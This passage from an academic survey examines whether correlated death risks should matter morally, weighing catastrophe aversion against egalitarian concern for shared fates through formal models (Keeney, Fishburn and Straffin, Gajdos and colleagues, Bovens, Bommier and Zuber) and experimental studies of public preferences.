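Suppose an evaluator prefers independent risks to Ann's certain death. Keeney's framework can represent this preference only as a liking for spread, which would commit the evaluator to preferring independent risks to opposite fates as well. But the preference could instead reflect a concern for equal risks, which gives no reason to favour either of those two prospects, because Ann and Bob have equal risks in both. The evaluator could consistently rank opposite fates first, independent risks second and Ann's certain death last. For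 example, taking the expectation of $-d^2$ and subtracting the gap between Ann's and Bob's risks gives −1 for opposite fates, −1.5 for independent risks and −2 for Ann's certain death. An evaluator who used this rule would welcome any equalisation of independent risks, but would prefer the less catastrophic prospect whenever the individual risks are fixed.

The same mistake is easy to make when testing people's attitudes. Hammerton and colleagues (1982), in *Equity and Public Risk: Some Empirical Results*, asked about a choice between the certain loss of one unidentified life among $N$ people and an independent $1/N$ risk of death for each of them. They read Keeney as showing that a preference for more equal risks favours the second option. But if everyone is equally likely to be the victim, each person's risk is $1/N$ under both options.

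The theorem about the spread of deaths still holds despite Broome's objection, because it is a fact about probabilities. An evaluator who uses expected utility, with utility depending only on the number of deaths, still can't both favour equal risks and be catastrophe averse. Anyone who values both aims will sometimes have to trade one against the other. But we can't infer from a person's support for equal risks that she likes to gamble with lives. The later paper *Evaluating Decision Strategies for Equity of Public Risks* (Keeney and Winkler, 1985) separates the fairness of the process from the fairness of the resulting deaths, and builds a utility model that includes both as well as the loss of life. Such a model can express a concern for fairness because its utility doesn't depend only on the number of deaths.

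### Equalising risks that are correlated

Bernard and colleagues extend Keeney's theorem to risks that aren't independent. They first hold two people's individual risks fixed and show that four changes are equivalent. If one of them happens, so do the others:

- the chance that both people die rises;
- the correlation between their risks rises;
- the distribution of deaths becomes more catastrophic;
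- the variance of the number of deaths rises.

The earlier formula for joint death shows that the first two go together. The other two follow because raising the chance of joint death by $\gamma$ again changes expected value by $\gamma$ times Keeney's bracket, which is never positive when $f$ is concave.

They then let the individual risks change too. Suppose Ann's risk is 1/2 and Bob's is 1/4, and the two are independent. A policy equalises their risks at 3/8 each. The result depends on the new correlation, $r$:

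| | $r$ | No deaths | One death | Two deaths | Expected value of $-d^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the policy | 0 | 3/8 | 1/2 | 1/8 | −1 |
| After: never both die | −0.6 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 0 | −0.75 |
| After: slight negative correlation | −0.07 | 3/8 | 1/2 | 1/8 | −1 |
| After: independent | 0 | 25/64 | 30/64 | 9/64 | −1.03 |
| After: both die or neither does | 1 | 5/8 | 0 | 3/8 | −1.5 |

The independent case is the one that Keeney's theorem covers, and the policy does make the distribution slightly more catastrophic there. But it makes the distribution less catastrophic if Ann and Bob never die together, and leaves it exactly as it was if $r$ is −1/15. In general, if $\pi$ is the original chance of joint death and the new risks are $p_1'$ and $p_2'$, the critical correlation is

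$$r^* = \frac{\pi - p_1'p_2'}{\sqrt{p_1'(1-p_1')\,p_2'(1-p_2')}}.$$

This is the correlation at which the chance of joint death stays at $\pi$. Equalising the risks makes the distribution more catastrophic if the correlation is above this level, and less catastrophic if it is below. Bernard and colleagues prove that equalising the risks always makes the distribution more catastrophic if the correlation stays the same or rises. A regulator who wants both more equal risks and fewer joint deaths must therefore also reduce the correlation. For example, if Ann works a greater number of dangerous shifts than Bob and they sometimes work together, a new rota could give them the same number of these shifts and never schedule them together.

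Small risks leave much less room for such improvements. Suppose Ann's risk of death is 3 in 1,000 and Bob's is an independent 1 in 1,000, so the chance that both die is 3 in a million. If a policy gives each of them a risk of 2 in 1,000, the chance that both die can fall by at most 3 in a million, but it could rise by almost 2,000 in a million. For hazards like these, checking that a policy doesn't create a common cause of death is more important than looking for a policy that makes deaths less likely to coincide.

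### Why the equivalence fails for three people

With two people, there are three possible death tolls. Their probabilities must add up to 1 and give the required expected number of deaths, so only one probability, such as the chance that both die, is free to vary. All the measures therefore rise and fall together. With three people, there are four possible tolls and two probabilities are free to vary, so the measures can disagree.

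The three patterns for Ann, Bob and Cleo, for example, have the same variance, so the function $-d^2$ gives them all a value of −3. Another evaluator might count only the deaths beyond the first, and a third might count only the deaths beyond the second. Both of these evaluators use functions that are concave but not strictly concave.

| | Expected deaths beyond the first | Expected deaths beyond the second |
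|---|---|---|
| All three independent | 0.625 | 0.125 |
| Cleo dies if exactly one of the others does | 0.75 | 0 |
| The reverse pattern | 0.5 | 0.25 |

Lower numbers are better, and the patterns rank in opposite orders in the two columns. So no pattern is more catastrophic than another, even though all three people are more likely to die together in some patterns than in others. Bernard and colleagues use the same two functions to show that a higher chance of everyone dying doesn't always make a distribution more catastrophic.

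Even Keeney's theorem can fail if every pair of risks is uncorrelated but the risks aren't independent across the whole group. In Bernard and colleagues' example, Ann's risk is 3/4, Bob's is 1/4 and Cleo's is 1/2, and there is a 1/8 chance that all three die. A policy then equalises Ann's and Bob's risks at 1/2, and Cleo now dies if and only if exactly one of the others does. Every pair is uncorrelated before and after. The variance of the death toll rises from 5/8 to 3/4, as we would expect from Keeney's theorem, but all three can no longer die, so an evaluator who mainly fears losing the whole group should welcome the policy.

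Some results carry over to larger groups. If a transfer of risk between two people doesn't change the pattern of deaths among everyone else, the pair's critical correlation still determines how the transfer is evaluated. The most and least catastrophic arrangements are also clear. In the most catastrophic, people die together as far as their individual risks allow, so anyone with a lower risk dies only when everyone with a higher risk does. In the least catastrophic, the death toll never varies by more than one. The ranking of arrangements between these extremes often depends on the evaluator's $f$.

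### Reasons for catastrophe aversion

Most of the reasons people give for counting Bob's death as worse if Ann also dies concern further harms. For example, Rheinberger and Treich mention that the US president and vice president don't travel together. If each flight had a 1% chance of crashing, separate flights would nearly double the chance of losing at least one of them, from 1% to 1.99%, but cut the chance of losing both from 1% to 0.01%. Losing both at once is worse for the country, which would suddenly have neither leader, but no worse for the victims themselves.

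A larger disaster can do similar damage to a community. Suppose a village of 100 people needs at least 60 of them to keep its clinic and school running. Each living person has well-being 1, or 0.7 if fewer than 60 remain. If ten people are certain to die, total well-being is 90. If there is a 1 in 5 chance that 50 people die, the expected number of deaths is still ten, but expected total well-being is only 87. A utilitarian therefore prefers the scattered deaths, despite being neutral about correlation as such.

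Harms beyond the deaths themselves can also favour a shared fate. Rheinberger and Treich quote the economist Thomas Schelling's example of a family of four who must fly and can choose among four aircraft, one of which has an unknown defect. Each person's chance of survival is the same however the family divides itself. Schelling thought the family should fly together, because this almost removes the risk of bereavement.

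These harms are good reasons to care about how deaths are distributed, but they don't support a general rule that each further death matters more than the last. Once the village has lost its clinic and school, further deaths can't cause that loss a second time. The damage may rise sharply at one point and then level off, in which case no concave function fits it across the whole range. If a regulator has already counted the damage to survivors elsewhere in the analysis, a concave $f$ will count it twice.

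Rheinberger and Treich also discuss a comparison by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. One hazard has a 1 in a million chance of killing 200 million people, another has an even chance of killing 400, and a third is certain to kill 200. Each hazard has an expected toll of 200 deaths. Sunstein would give priority to the first, arguing that losing 200 million people, about two-thirds of the US population when he wrote, would harm society much more than a million times as much as losing 200. This argument is most convincing as a claim about the effects on survivors. It seems much less plausible that a person's death is worse in itself because millions of strangers die too.

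People may also be willing to pay extra to avoid catastrophes because they dread them. When the judge and legal scholar Richard Posner estimated the cost of human extinction, he used a deliberately high value of $28 million per life to reflect the horror of it. Dread harms people who live in fear whether or not the disaster happens, so it should be counted in their well-being. The probabilities of rare disasters are also often uncertain, which is a reason to examine the estimates carefully, but the same would be true of a poorly understood hazard that killed people one at a time.

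An intrinsic case for catastrophe aversion cannot rely on any of these effects. One common argument compares society to a cautious person. Rheinberger and Treich observe that economic models of climate catastrophe often treat society as a single representative agent and assume that it should avoid large losses for the same reasons an individual would. The comparison is weak when the losses are deaths. Losing a thousand pounds may hurt someone more if she has already lost a thousand, but Bob loses no more by dying if Ann has died too, because no single person suffers both deaths.

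A defender might say instead that the group itself has value, as a people or a culture does, and that its disappearance is bad even if nobody is left to miss it. This could justify a special aversion to losing everyone, but in a city of a million it gives no reason to prefer 10 certain deaths to an even chance of none or 20. The view that catastrophes are intrinsically worse also has to outweigh the egalitarian's reason for preferring a shared fate. Catastrophe aversion is therefore much easier to defend as a response to further harms than as a basic principle.

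Some regulators build catastrophe aversion into their rules. Several European countries limit how often accidents that kill $d$ or more people may happen, and lower the limit as $d$ rises. If the limit is inversely proportional to $d$, accidents that kill 100 or more people may happen 1/100 as often as those that kill at least one. If it is inversely proportional to $d^2$, they may happen only 1/10,000 as often. Rheinberger and Treich consider a limit catastrophe averse if it falls faster than $1/d$, and argue that such criteria lack a good theoretical foundation.

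### Catastrophe aversion and social discounting

Bommier and Zuber (2008), in *Can preferences for catastrophe avoidance reconcile social discounting with intergenerational equity?*, apply catastrophe aversion to social discounting. Economists usually discount the well-being of future generations, often by 1% to 5% a year. Many philosophers object that a person's date of birth shouldn't affect how much she counts. One reply is that the world may end before later generations exist. If this has probability $p$ in each period, a utilitarian who treats all generations equally will discount at the rate $p$. But a 5% annual rate would then imply a better than even chance that the world ends within 14 years.

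Bommier and Zuber want a higher discount rate without such a gloomy forecast and without any bias against later generations. They assume that the planner takes expectations, and they add three axioms:

- **Restricted Pareto.** If every generation prefers one prospect to another and the generations' risks are independent, so does the planner.
- **Independence of the utilities of the dead.** The well-being of past generations makes no difference to present choices.
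- **Anonymity.** If we exchange two generations' levels of well-being in a certain history, the history is equally good.

The ordinary Pareto principle would leave only the utilitarian sum. Because the restricted version is silent about collective risks, it also allows

$$U = \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\Big(1 - \prod_t (1-\varepsilon u_t)\Big),$$

where $u_t$ is the well-being of generation $t$, and a generation that never exists gets 0. With two generations, this is $u_1 + u_2 - \varepsilon u_1u_2$. A positive $\varepsilon$ makes each generation's well-being add less if the other is also well off. Applied to Ann and Bob, the formula gives $1-\varepsilon/2$ for a shared fate, $1-\varepsilon/4$ for independent risks and 1 for opposite fates. The planner is catastrophe averse if $\varepsilon$ is positive, and prefers a shared fate if it is negative. The sum is the limiting case as $\varepsilon$ approaches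 0.

If every generation that exists has the same well-being $u$, each further generation adds a fraction $\varepsilon u$ less than the one before. Bommier and Zuber call this fraction the *index of catastrophe avoidance*, and they prove that the discount rate is

$$p + (1-p)\,\varepsilon u.$$

With $p$ at 0.1% and an index of 2%, the planner discounts at about 2.1% per period. The rate stays near 2% even if $p$ is almost zero, because a later generation exists only in histories that contain all the earlier ones, and a gain in well-being counts for less in these longer histories. An earlier generation also exists in short histories, where its gain counts for more. The planner especially wants to avoid a history in which a few generations give up most of their resources for successors who never exist.

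This shows that a planner can discount later generations without counting people differently by their date of birth. But with an index of 2%, the existence of the hundredth generation adds only about 14% as much value as that of the first. Total value also has a ceiling of $1/\varepsilon$. If $u$ is 1, $\varepsilon$ is 0.02 and $p$ is 0.1%, an endless plan is worth about 47.6 out of a possible 50. Doubling every generation's well-being raises that only to about 48.8, whereas it would double the value for a utilitarian. Long histories are close to the ceiling, so the choice between plans depends mostly on what would happen if the world ended early.

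Bommier and Zuber acknowledge that their planner would rather be sure to lose the last generation than take an even chance of losing the last two or neither. They note the conflict with ex post equality that Fleurbaey pointed out, but don't take a side. They also apply Keeney's idea, which was about people who die, to people who never exist. We could think a disaster is worse when it kills many people at once and still deny that failing to exist is a loss of the same kind.

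Bommier, Lanz and Zuber (2013), in *Models-as-Usual for Unusual Risks?*, later applied the multiplicative formula to an economy in which pollution can cause a catastrophic collapse. They show that, for a given interest rate and without any harm from pollution, this formula and ordinary discounted utility can both account for the same "business as usual" economy. We therefore can't tell from how such an economy saves and invests whether its planner is averse to catastrophes or just impatient.

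## Does it matter who dies with whom?

An evaluator who considers only the number of deaths has no reason to prefer a coin toss between Ann and Bob to Ann's certain death. She can have a reason if she also considers each person's risk. With two people, the individual risks and the chance of each death toll determine the probability of every outcome, because the chance of two deaths is the chance that both die. But with three or more people, two prospects can have the same individual risks and the same chance of each death toll, and still differ in who dies with whom.

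### Measures that use individual risks and death tolls

Sarin (1983), in *Measuring Equity in Public Risk*, scores a prospect on the number of deaths, the equality of the outcomes and the equality of the individual risks. Outcomes are most equal when everyone or nobody dies, and least equal when half the population does. In the simplest version, with $d$ deaths among $n$ people whose risks $p_i$ average $\bar p$, the score is

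$$-a\,E\Big(\frac{d}{n}\Big)^2 + b\,E\Big(\frac{2d-n}{n}\Big)^2 - c\sum_i|p_i-\bar p|,$$

where $a$, $b$ and $c$ are the weights on the three concerns. For Ann and Bob, this gives:

| | Score |
|---|---|
| Shared fate | $-0.5a + b$ |
| Independent risks | $-0.375a + 0.5b$ |
| Opposite fates | $-0.25a$ |
| Ann is sure to die | $-0.25a - c$ |

Ann and Bob's three tables score the same if $b$ is exactly a quarter of $a$. A shared fate scores better if $b$ is larger, and opposite fates score better if it is smaller. Sarin calculates the last term from each person's overall risk, so a coin toss between Ann and Bob scores better than choosing Ann outright.

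Keeney and Winkler's model, described in the previous section, combines the same three concerns. Fishburn and Straffin (1989), in *Equity Considerations in Public Risks Evaluation*, looked for the assumption that would justify using only individual risks and death tolls. As Gajdos and colleagues explain it, the assumption concerns a particular kind of swap. Take two groups of the same size, $A$ and $B$, with no members in common, and two sets of other people, $C$ and $D$, one of which may be empty. Then change four probabilities by the same small amount:

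- The chance that exactly $A$ and $C$ die goes down, and so does the chance that exactly $B$ and $D$ die.
- The chance that exactly $B$ and $C$ die goes up, and so does the chance that exactly $A$ and $D$ die.

Nobody's own risk changes, since each person loses as much probability of death as she gains. The chance of each death toll doesn't change either, because $A$ and $B$ are the same size. Fishburn and Straffin's condition is that such a swap never makes a prospect better or worse. They prove that a complete, transitive and continuous ranking satisfies this condition exactly when it ranks two prospects equally whenever they have the same individual risks and the same chance of each toll. They intended the condition for populations whose members differ only in their exposure to risk.

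Recent work still relies on these two kinds of information. *Equity and Aggregate Ambiguity* (2026) measures equity by each person's chance of survival and compares policies by the possible distributions of total deaths under each, regardless of who dies.

### The lifeboat and the factory

Gajdos and colleagues use a sinking boat to show why the death toll might matter when individual risks are equal. The boat has four passengers and a lifeboat built for two. The skipper, who will stay aboard, can hold a fair lottery for the two places, so that exactly two passengers die. Or he can let all four board the lifeboat, which then has an even chance of sinking and killing them all. Each passenger has a 1/2 chance of death either way. Someone who wants to avoid catastrophes will choose the lottery, and someone who wants the passengers to share a fate will let them all board. Fishburn and Straffin's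 condition allows either choice, because the possible death tolls differ.

The condition does settle their next example. A factory has five workers, whom we can call Ann, Bob, Cleo, Dev and Eve, and a day of four shifts. There is a 1/8 chance of an accident in each shift, at most one accident can happen, and it would kill everyone at work at the time. Ann always works shifts 1 and 2, Bob works shift 3 and Cleo works shift 4. Dev and Eve work two consecutive shifts together, and the manager can choose which. These are the people an accident would kill:

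| | Shift 1 | Shift 2 | Shift 3 | Shift 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roster 1 | Ann | Ann | Bob, Dev, Eve | Cleo, Dev, Eve |
| Roster 2 | Ann, Dev, Eve | Ann, Dev, Eve | Bob | Cleo |
| Roster 3 | Ann | Ann, Dev, Eve | Bob, Dev, Eve | Cleo |

Under every roster, Ann, Dev and Eve each have a 1/4 chance of dying, and Bob and Cleo each have a 1/8 chance. The chance that nobody dies is always 1/2, the chance of one death is 1/4 and the chance of three is 1/4. One of Fishburn and Straffin's swaps turns Roster 1 into Roster 3. Ann exchanges a 1/8 chance of dying alone for a 1/8 chance of dying with Dev and Eve, and Cleo does the opposite. Another swap, between Ann and Bob, turns Roster 3 into Roster 2. All three rosters must therefore be equally good.

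Gajdos and colleagues reject this conclusion because the rosters divide the risk of a solitary death differently:

| | Chance of dying alone | Chance of dying in a group of three |
|---|---|---|
| Roster 1 | Ann 1/4 | Bob and Cleo 1/8 each, Dev and Eve 1/4 each |
| Roster 2 | Bob and Cleo 1/8 each | Ann, Dev and Eve 1/4 each |
| Roster 3 | Ann and Cleo 1/8 each | Ann and Bob 1/8 each, Dev and Eve 1/4 each |

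They think it is better, other things being equal, to spread each kind of risk more evenly. Roster 3 is then better than Roster 1, which gives Ann the whole risk of dying alone, and better than Roster 2, which concentrates the risk of dying in a group of three on fewer people.

### A weaker condition

Their alternative requires indifference only when $C$ and $D$ are also the same size. The swaps between rosters don't qualify, since Ann, Bob and Cleo exchange dying alone for dying with two others. Gajdos and colleagues prove that a continuous ranking meets this weaker condition exactly when it depends only on each person's chance of dying in a group of each size. Adding up Ann's chances over all group sizes gives her overall risk. Adding up everyone's chances of dying in a group of $k$, and dividing by $k$, gives the chance of $k$ deaths. These chances therefore give the evaluator all the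 information she had before, and more.

She still has to keep track of far less than the full pattern of who dies in which states. With 20 people, the full pattern takes 1,048,575 numbers, each person's chances of dying in a group of each size take 381, and individual risks and death tolls together take 39.

To rank the rosters, suppose that the evaluator squares each person's chance of dying in a group of a given size, adds up the squares, and multiplies by a weight for that size, $h_1$ for dying alone and $h_3$ for dying in a group of three. Squaring penalises a concentrated risk. After multiplying through by 64, the penalties are:

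| | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Roster 1 | $4h_1 + 10h_3$ |
| Roster 2 | $2h_1 + 12h_3$ |
| Roster 3 | $2h_1 + 10h_3$ |

Roster 3 has the lowest penalty whatever the weights. Roster 2 comes second if $h_1$ is larger than $h_3$, and Roster 1 comes second if $h_3$ is larger. Gajdos and colleagues associate a strong aversion to dying alone with a larger $h_3$ in their formal analysis, but this seems to be a slip, because in their formula, as here, a larger $h_1$ makes solitary deaths count for more. That favours Roster 2, as they suggest in their informal discussion.

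### Families and towns

The weaker condition depends on how many people die with Ann, but not on who they are. Suppose Ann and Bob are one couple, Cleo and Dev are another, and a coin toss decides which of two pairs dies. The pairs could be the couples, or they could be Ann with Cleo and Bob with Dev. In both cases, each person has a 1/2 chance of dying, always in a group of two, so even the weaker condition requires indifference between the two cases.

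In *Dispersive Equity and Social Risk*, Fishburn and Sarin (1991) develop a theory of how deaths are spread across groups, as a separate matter from how bad it is for a given number of people to die. They distinguish this *dispersive equity* from equity between individuals' risks, equity between groups' risks and equity of social outcomes. In the example, the couples face equal risks whichever way the coin is used, but the deaths are more dispersed if one person from each couple dies.

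Whether we should want dispersion depends on the group. If the two couples have young children, taking one parent from each leaves no child an orphan. Gajdos and colleagues mention orphans as a reason to care who dies together. If the couples have no children, taking one person from each leaves two bereaved partners, while taking both members of one couple leaves none. Spreading deaths across several towns can also keep each town functioning, whereas the village in the earlier example lost its clinic and school. As with the village, an evaluator who includes these harms in the table of well-being may have no further reason to favour dispersion.

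### Bovens's Distribution View

The philosopher Luc Bovens separates the concerns by asking which part of the table each one is about. Bovens (2014), in *Evaluating risky prospects*, imagines a regulator who can afford to make only some foods safe. There are three people and three equally likely states. A person has well-being 1 if she eats the unregulated food and stays healthy, and 0 if it kills her. Regulation would keep everyone alive but lower everyone's well-being to 2/3, because of its cost and the lost pleasure of eating raw food. The risk can take three forms:

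- **Correlated risk.** Everyone dies in one state and nobody dies in the other two.
- **Anti-correlated risk.** Exactly one person dies in each state, a different person each time.
- **Focused risk.** The same person dies in every state, as when a food is dangerous only to the elderly.

The average expected well-being is 2/3 in every case, with or without regulation, so a utilitarian is indifferent. Bovens identifies four kinds of spread that might bother someone else. To measure each one, he replaces an ordinary average with the square of the average square root, the same formula that earlier gave the equally distributed equivalent. Someone with only one of the concerns would value the prospects as follows:

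| Concern | Correlated | Anti-correlated | Focused | Regulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inequality between people within a state | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.67 |
| Differences between states in average well-being | 0.44 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Inequality between people's expectations | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.67 |
| Uncertainty about each person's own fate | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Only the top two concerns distinguish correlated from anti-correlated risk, and they rank these risks in opposite orders. The other two concerns depend only on each individual's own risk.

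Bovens allows one evaluator to hold all four concerns, with different strengths. In the ex post part of the evaluation, the evaluator applies one curve to people's well-being within each state and another to the results across states. If the curves are the same, they cancel out, and the ranking matches ex post prioritarianism and ignores correlation. Correlated risk is better if the evaluator is more sensitive to inequality within states, and worse if she is more sensitive to differences between them. She then averages this ex post value with an ex ante value, which doesn't change whether correlated risk is better or worse, as in the earlier mixtures.

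Bovens thinks the context should determine how much each concern matters. Avoiding a catastrophe may matter most if the food kills people, while inequality may matter more if it leaves them with ruinous medical bills. The same choice arises for benefits. In *The Ethics of Making Risky Decisions for Others*, Bovens considers a donor who could give to deworming programmes, which are cheap and might do a great deal of good or almost none. Their successes in different places are probably correlated. A charity with many different projects may do less good in expectation but is more likely to do some good.

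This flexibility makes the Distribution View more useful for describing people's concerns than for deciding which concerns they should have. The formula can also give extreme results. Bovens measures sensitivity on a scale where 0 is neutral and the square root corresponds to 1/2, and in one illustration he sets the sensitivity to differences between states at 3/2. At any value of 1 or more, a prospect with any chance that everybody dies has an ex post value of 0, so a one in a billion chance is as bad as a certainty in the ex post part of the evaluation.

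### Is company in death part of well-being?

Gajdos and colleagues suggest that soldiers should perhaps patrol together because death is easier to face in company. If so, dying in company is better for the soldier, and the table should already include that benefit. Bovens (2014), in *Concerns for the Poorly Off in Ordering Risky Prospects*, likewise counts a sole survivor's loneliness as part of that survivor's well-being. The planner adds her own aversion to risk and inequality when she decides for others, and Bovens warns that including this aversion in people's well-being would count it twice.

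We can apply this to the factory. Let a worker have well-being 1 if she lives, 0.2 if she dies with others and 0 if she dies alone. Each worker's expected well-being is then:

| | Ann | Bob | Cleo | Dev | Eve | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roster 1 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 4.15 |
| Roster 2 | 0.80 | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 4.15 |
| Roster 3 | 0.775 | 0.90 | 0.875 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 4.15 |

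The totals are equal because there is a 1/4 chance under every roster that somebody dies alone. The rosters produce the same outcomes with the same probabilities, except for who is affected, so no impartial ex post view can distinguish them, even an egalitarian one. To rank the rosters, an evaluator who is averse to solitary deaths also has to care about how the *chance* of a solitary death is divided, which is an ex ante concern.

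But an ex ante prioritarian would choose Roster 2, not Roster 3. Ann is already twice as likely to die as Bob or Cleo, so she has the strongest claim to be spared the risk of dying alone. Gajdos and colleagues' formula doesn't reflect this claim because it spreads the risk of a solitary death separately from the risk of dying in a group, without accounting for who is worse off overall. And if dying alone were no worse for anyone than dying with others, it is hard to see why we should spread the risk of it at all.

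The model's notion of company is also rather crude. It counts three soldiers who die miles apart on the same night as a group of three, although each died alone. If company matters because it comforts the dying, the evaluator needs to know who would be together and how much that would comfort them.

The egalitarian argument for a shared fate applies even if Ann and Bob never meet and neither learns what happened to the other, so it doesn't depend on their taking comfort in sharing a fate. It applies because the inequality between them is a feature of the outcome as a whole, and we cannot record that inequality in either person's well-being.

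## What do people prefer when asked?

Egalitarians and catastrophe-averse evaluators want opposite things for Ann and Bob, and both appeal to intuition. Regulators have often assumed that the public is catastrophe-averse. As Rheinberger and Treich note, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stated in 1975 that people seem to accept harm from many small accidents more readily than harm from rare, severe ones. When researchers asked people directly, most answers showed the opposite preference, but many of the questions changed other things besides the correlation between risks.

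### One certain death or a hundred small risks

Hammerton and colleagues asked 118 people to choose between two options for a population of 100. Either one anonymous person would certainly die, or each person would face an independent 1 in 100 risk of death. According to Rheinberger and Treich, 100 of the 118 chose the certain death, and Hammerton and colleagues concluded that most people are catastrophe averse. If the victim is chosen at random, each person's risk is 1 in 100 under both options, so the question isolates correlation. But the options also differ in whether anyone is sure to die. Under the independent risks, there is a 37% chance that nobody dies, a 37% chance of exactly one death and a 26% chance of two or more.

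When Keller and Sarin (1988) tried to replicate the finding in *Equity in Social Risk*, they got the opposite result, with 42 of their 53 subjects preferring the gamble. In *An experimental investigation of social risk preferences for health*, Attema, L'Haridon and van de Kuilen (2023) describe a similar question about a team of ten rescuers. The subjects preferred a 10% risk for each rescuer to the certain death of one. Attema and colleagues take this as evidence of aversion to unequal chances, but that is right only if the rescuer who will die is singled out in advance. If the team draws lots, each rescuer's risk is 10% either way, and the preference instead reflects the subjects' attitude to variation in the number of deaths.

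Another of Keller and Sarin's questions better tests whether people want others to share a fate. Miners are trapped in two places. A rescue party can pick one place at random and save the 50 miners there, or attempt both rescues, with an even chance of saving everyone or losing everyone. If the two groups are the same size, each miner has a 1/2 chance of dying under either plan. Most subjects chose to attempt both rescues, as an egalitarian would.

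Their serum question is less useful for this purpose. A hundred islanders, half of them northerners and half southerners, are at risk from a fatal disease, and there is only enough serum to give everyone a low dose or half of them a double dose. With equal doses, everyone has an independent 10% risk of death. If the northerners get all the serum, their risk is 5% and the southerners' is 15%. The expected number of deaths is 10 either way, and 52 of the 53 subjects chose equal doses. Rheinberger and Treich count this as evidence of *catastrophe acceptance*, the opposite of catastrophe aversion, because equal doses make the number of deaths more variable. But equal doses raise the standard deviation only from 2.96 to 3.00, while they cut the southerners' risk by a third. It is unlikely that anyone chose them for such a small increase in variability.

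Keller and Sarin also asked which options were fairer, and the answers matched the subjects' choices almost perfectly. That link may depend on culture. Bian and Keller (1999), in *Chinese and Americans Agree on What Is Fair*, surveyed Chinese students and junior professionals and compared their answers with those of Keller and Sarin's American subjects. The two groups had similar ideas about which options were fair, but the Chinese respondents' choices didn't follow their fairness judgments. So we can't assume that someone who calls an option fairer thinks it is better overall.

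### Lives saved and lives lost

The best-known experiment on choices of this kind was designed to study wording. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1981) described a disease that was expected to kill 600 people. One programme would lead to exactly 400 deaths. The other had a 1/3 chance that nobody would die and a 2/3 chance that all 600 would. Some subjects read about the number who would die, and others read about the number who would be saved. In 2001, James Druckman repeated the experiment and added a version that mentioned both numbers. Rheinberger and Treich report these results:

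| Wording | Chose the certain toll of 400 | Chose the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved (Tversky and Kahneman) | 72% | 28% |
| Lives lost (Tversky and Kahneman) | 22% | 78% |
| Lives saved (Druckman) | 68% | 32% |
| Lives lost (Druckman) | 23% | 77% |
| Both (Druckman) | 43% | 57% |

The question doesn't specify which 400 people would die. If each of the 600 is equally likely to be among them, everyone has a 2/3 chance of dying under both programmes, and the programmes differ only in whether everyone shares the same fate. The experiment then tests only attitudes to correlation, and the majority's attitude depends on whether the outcomes are described as deaths or as lives saved.

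Even information from outside the problem can change people's answers. Christopher Olivola and Namika Sagara (2009) first showed their subjects the death tolls of various events, and varied how those tolls were distributed. The distribution affected how willing the subjects were to gamble with lives.

### Large accidents and small ones

Rheinberger and Treich's list of life-and-death studies has 19 entries, of which they classify 13 as showing catastrophe acceptance, three as showing aversion and three as mixed. We know less about correlation than the tally suggests, because many of the studies ask about types of accident without saying who is exposed to them.

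Michael Jones-Lee and Graham Loomes (1995) asked 222 people whether 25 to 30 deaths in a single accident on the London Underground would be worse than 25 to 30 deaths in separate accidents. Only 20% thought the single accident was worse, and 67% thought the separate accidents were. But the total is the same in both cases, so anyone who cares only about the number of deaths should be indifferent, however catastrophe averse she is. The question therefore tested whether people mind deaths coming in one event, not whether they mind an uncertain total.

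In a study by Paul Slovic and colleagues (1984), more than 70% of several hundred students preferred to reduce the frequency of accidents that kill one person rather than accidents that kill 300, even though reducing the larger accidents would have cut expected deaths by 10%. Fredrik Carlsson and colleagues (2012) found a similar preference among the Swedish public when they asked about traffic safety. Public administrators were divided, with about 40% on each side and the rest indifferent.

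Other studies estimate how the badness of an accident grows with the number of deaths. In a 2010 experiment on road safety, Rheinberger assumed that an accident with $d$ deaths has a badness of $d^{\gamma}$ and estimated $\gamma$ at 0.84. An accident that kills six people is then about 4.5 times as bad as one that kills one person. Because $\gamma$ is below 1, each additional death adds less badness than the one before, so these subjects would prefer a more variable death toll for the same expected number of deaths.

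Philippe Hubert and colleagues (1991) found the reverse among 22 senior French administrators. They asked what chance of an accident killing 100 or 1,000 people would be as bad as a 1 in 10 chance of an accident killing 10. Someone who cared only about expected deaths would answer 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000. The administrators' answers implied strong catastrophe aversion. But the sample was small, and officials responsible for local safety may have had other constraints in mind.

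### Money and years of life

Researchers can run these experiments with real money, though not with real deaths. In *Managing social risks*, Rohde and Rohde (2015) asked subjects to choose how to allocate payoffs to ten other participants, with no effect on the subjects' own payoffs. Three of the allocations gave each recipient an even chance of €10 or €5. Each person could have a separate lottery, all ten could share the result of one lottery, or a random draw could give €10 to exactly five of them and €5 to the rest. Each person's risk is the same in all three cases, so comparing them isolates the effect of correlation.

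| | Expected inequality within the group | Standard deviation of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Separate lotteries | €2.36 | €7.91 |
| One shared lottery | €0 | €25 |
| Exactly five winners | €2.50 | €0 |

Inequality here is the standard deviation of the ten payoffs. Most subjects chose as if they liked unequal payoffs and an uncertain total but disliked unequal chances. Egalitarians would instead choose the shared lottery, and anyone averse to spread in the total would choose exactly five winners. Separate lotteries combine nearly all of the inequality with some of the uncertainty, and in an earlier experiment the same economists found a strong preference for giving each person an independent risk.

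A preference for independent risks over both shared and opposite fates is hard to fit into the ex post views discussed so far. For Ann and Bob, the probability of each outcome under independent risks is halfway between its probabilities under a shared fate and under opposite fates. An impartial evaluator who takes expectations therefore can't rank independent risks above both of the others. With ten people she can, but only if the value added by each extra winner rises over part of the range and falls over another part. Rohde and Rohde suggest a simpler explanation, that people dislike being responsible for what happens to others.

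Some experiments find that people fall into distinct types. *Measuring tastes for equity and aggregate wealth behind the veil of ignorance* pairs an investment choice with a choice between distributions of wealth, matched so that the subject's own chances are the same in both. Any difference between her two choices must then come from her attitude to what others get. One cluster of subjects favoured equality, another favoured total wealth, and a third was indifferent to both.

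In other experiments, the subjects' own money is at risk along with other people's. Rheinberger and Treich cite a 2014 study by Andreas Friedl and colleagues, in which people would pay more to insure against a loss that might hit them alone than against one that would hit everyone together. This could be a preference for a shared fate, but a person who suffers a loss alone also falls behind her neighbours, so she may only be protecting her own position.

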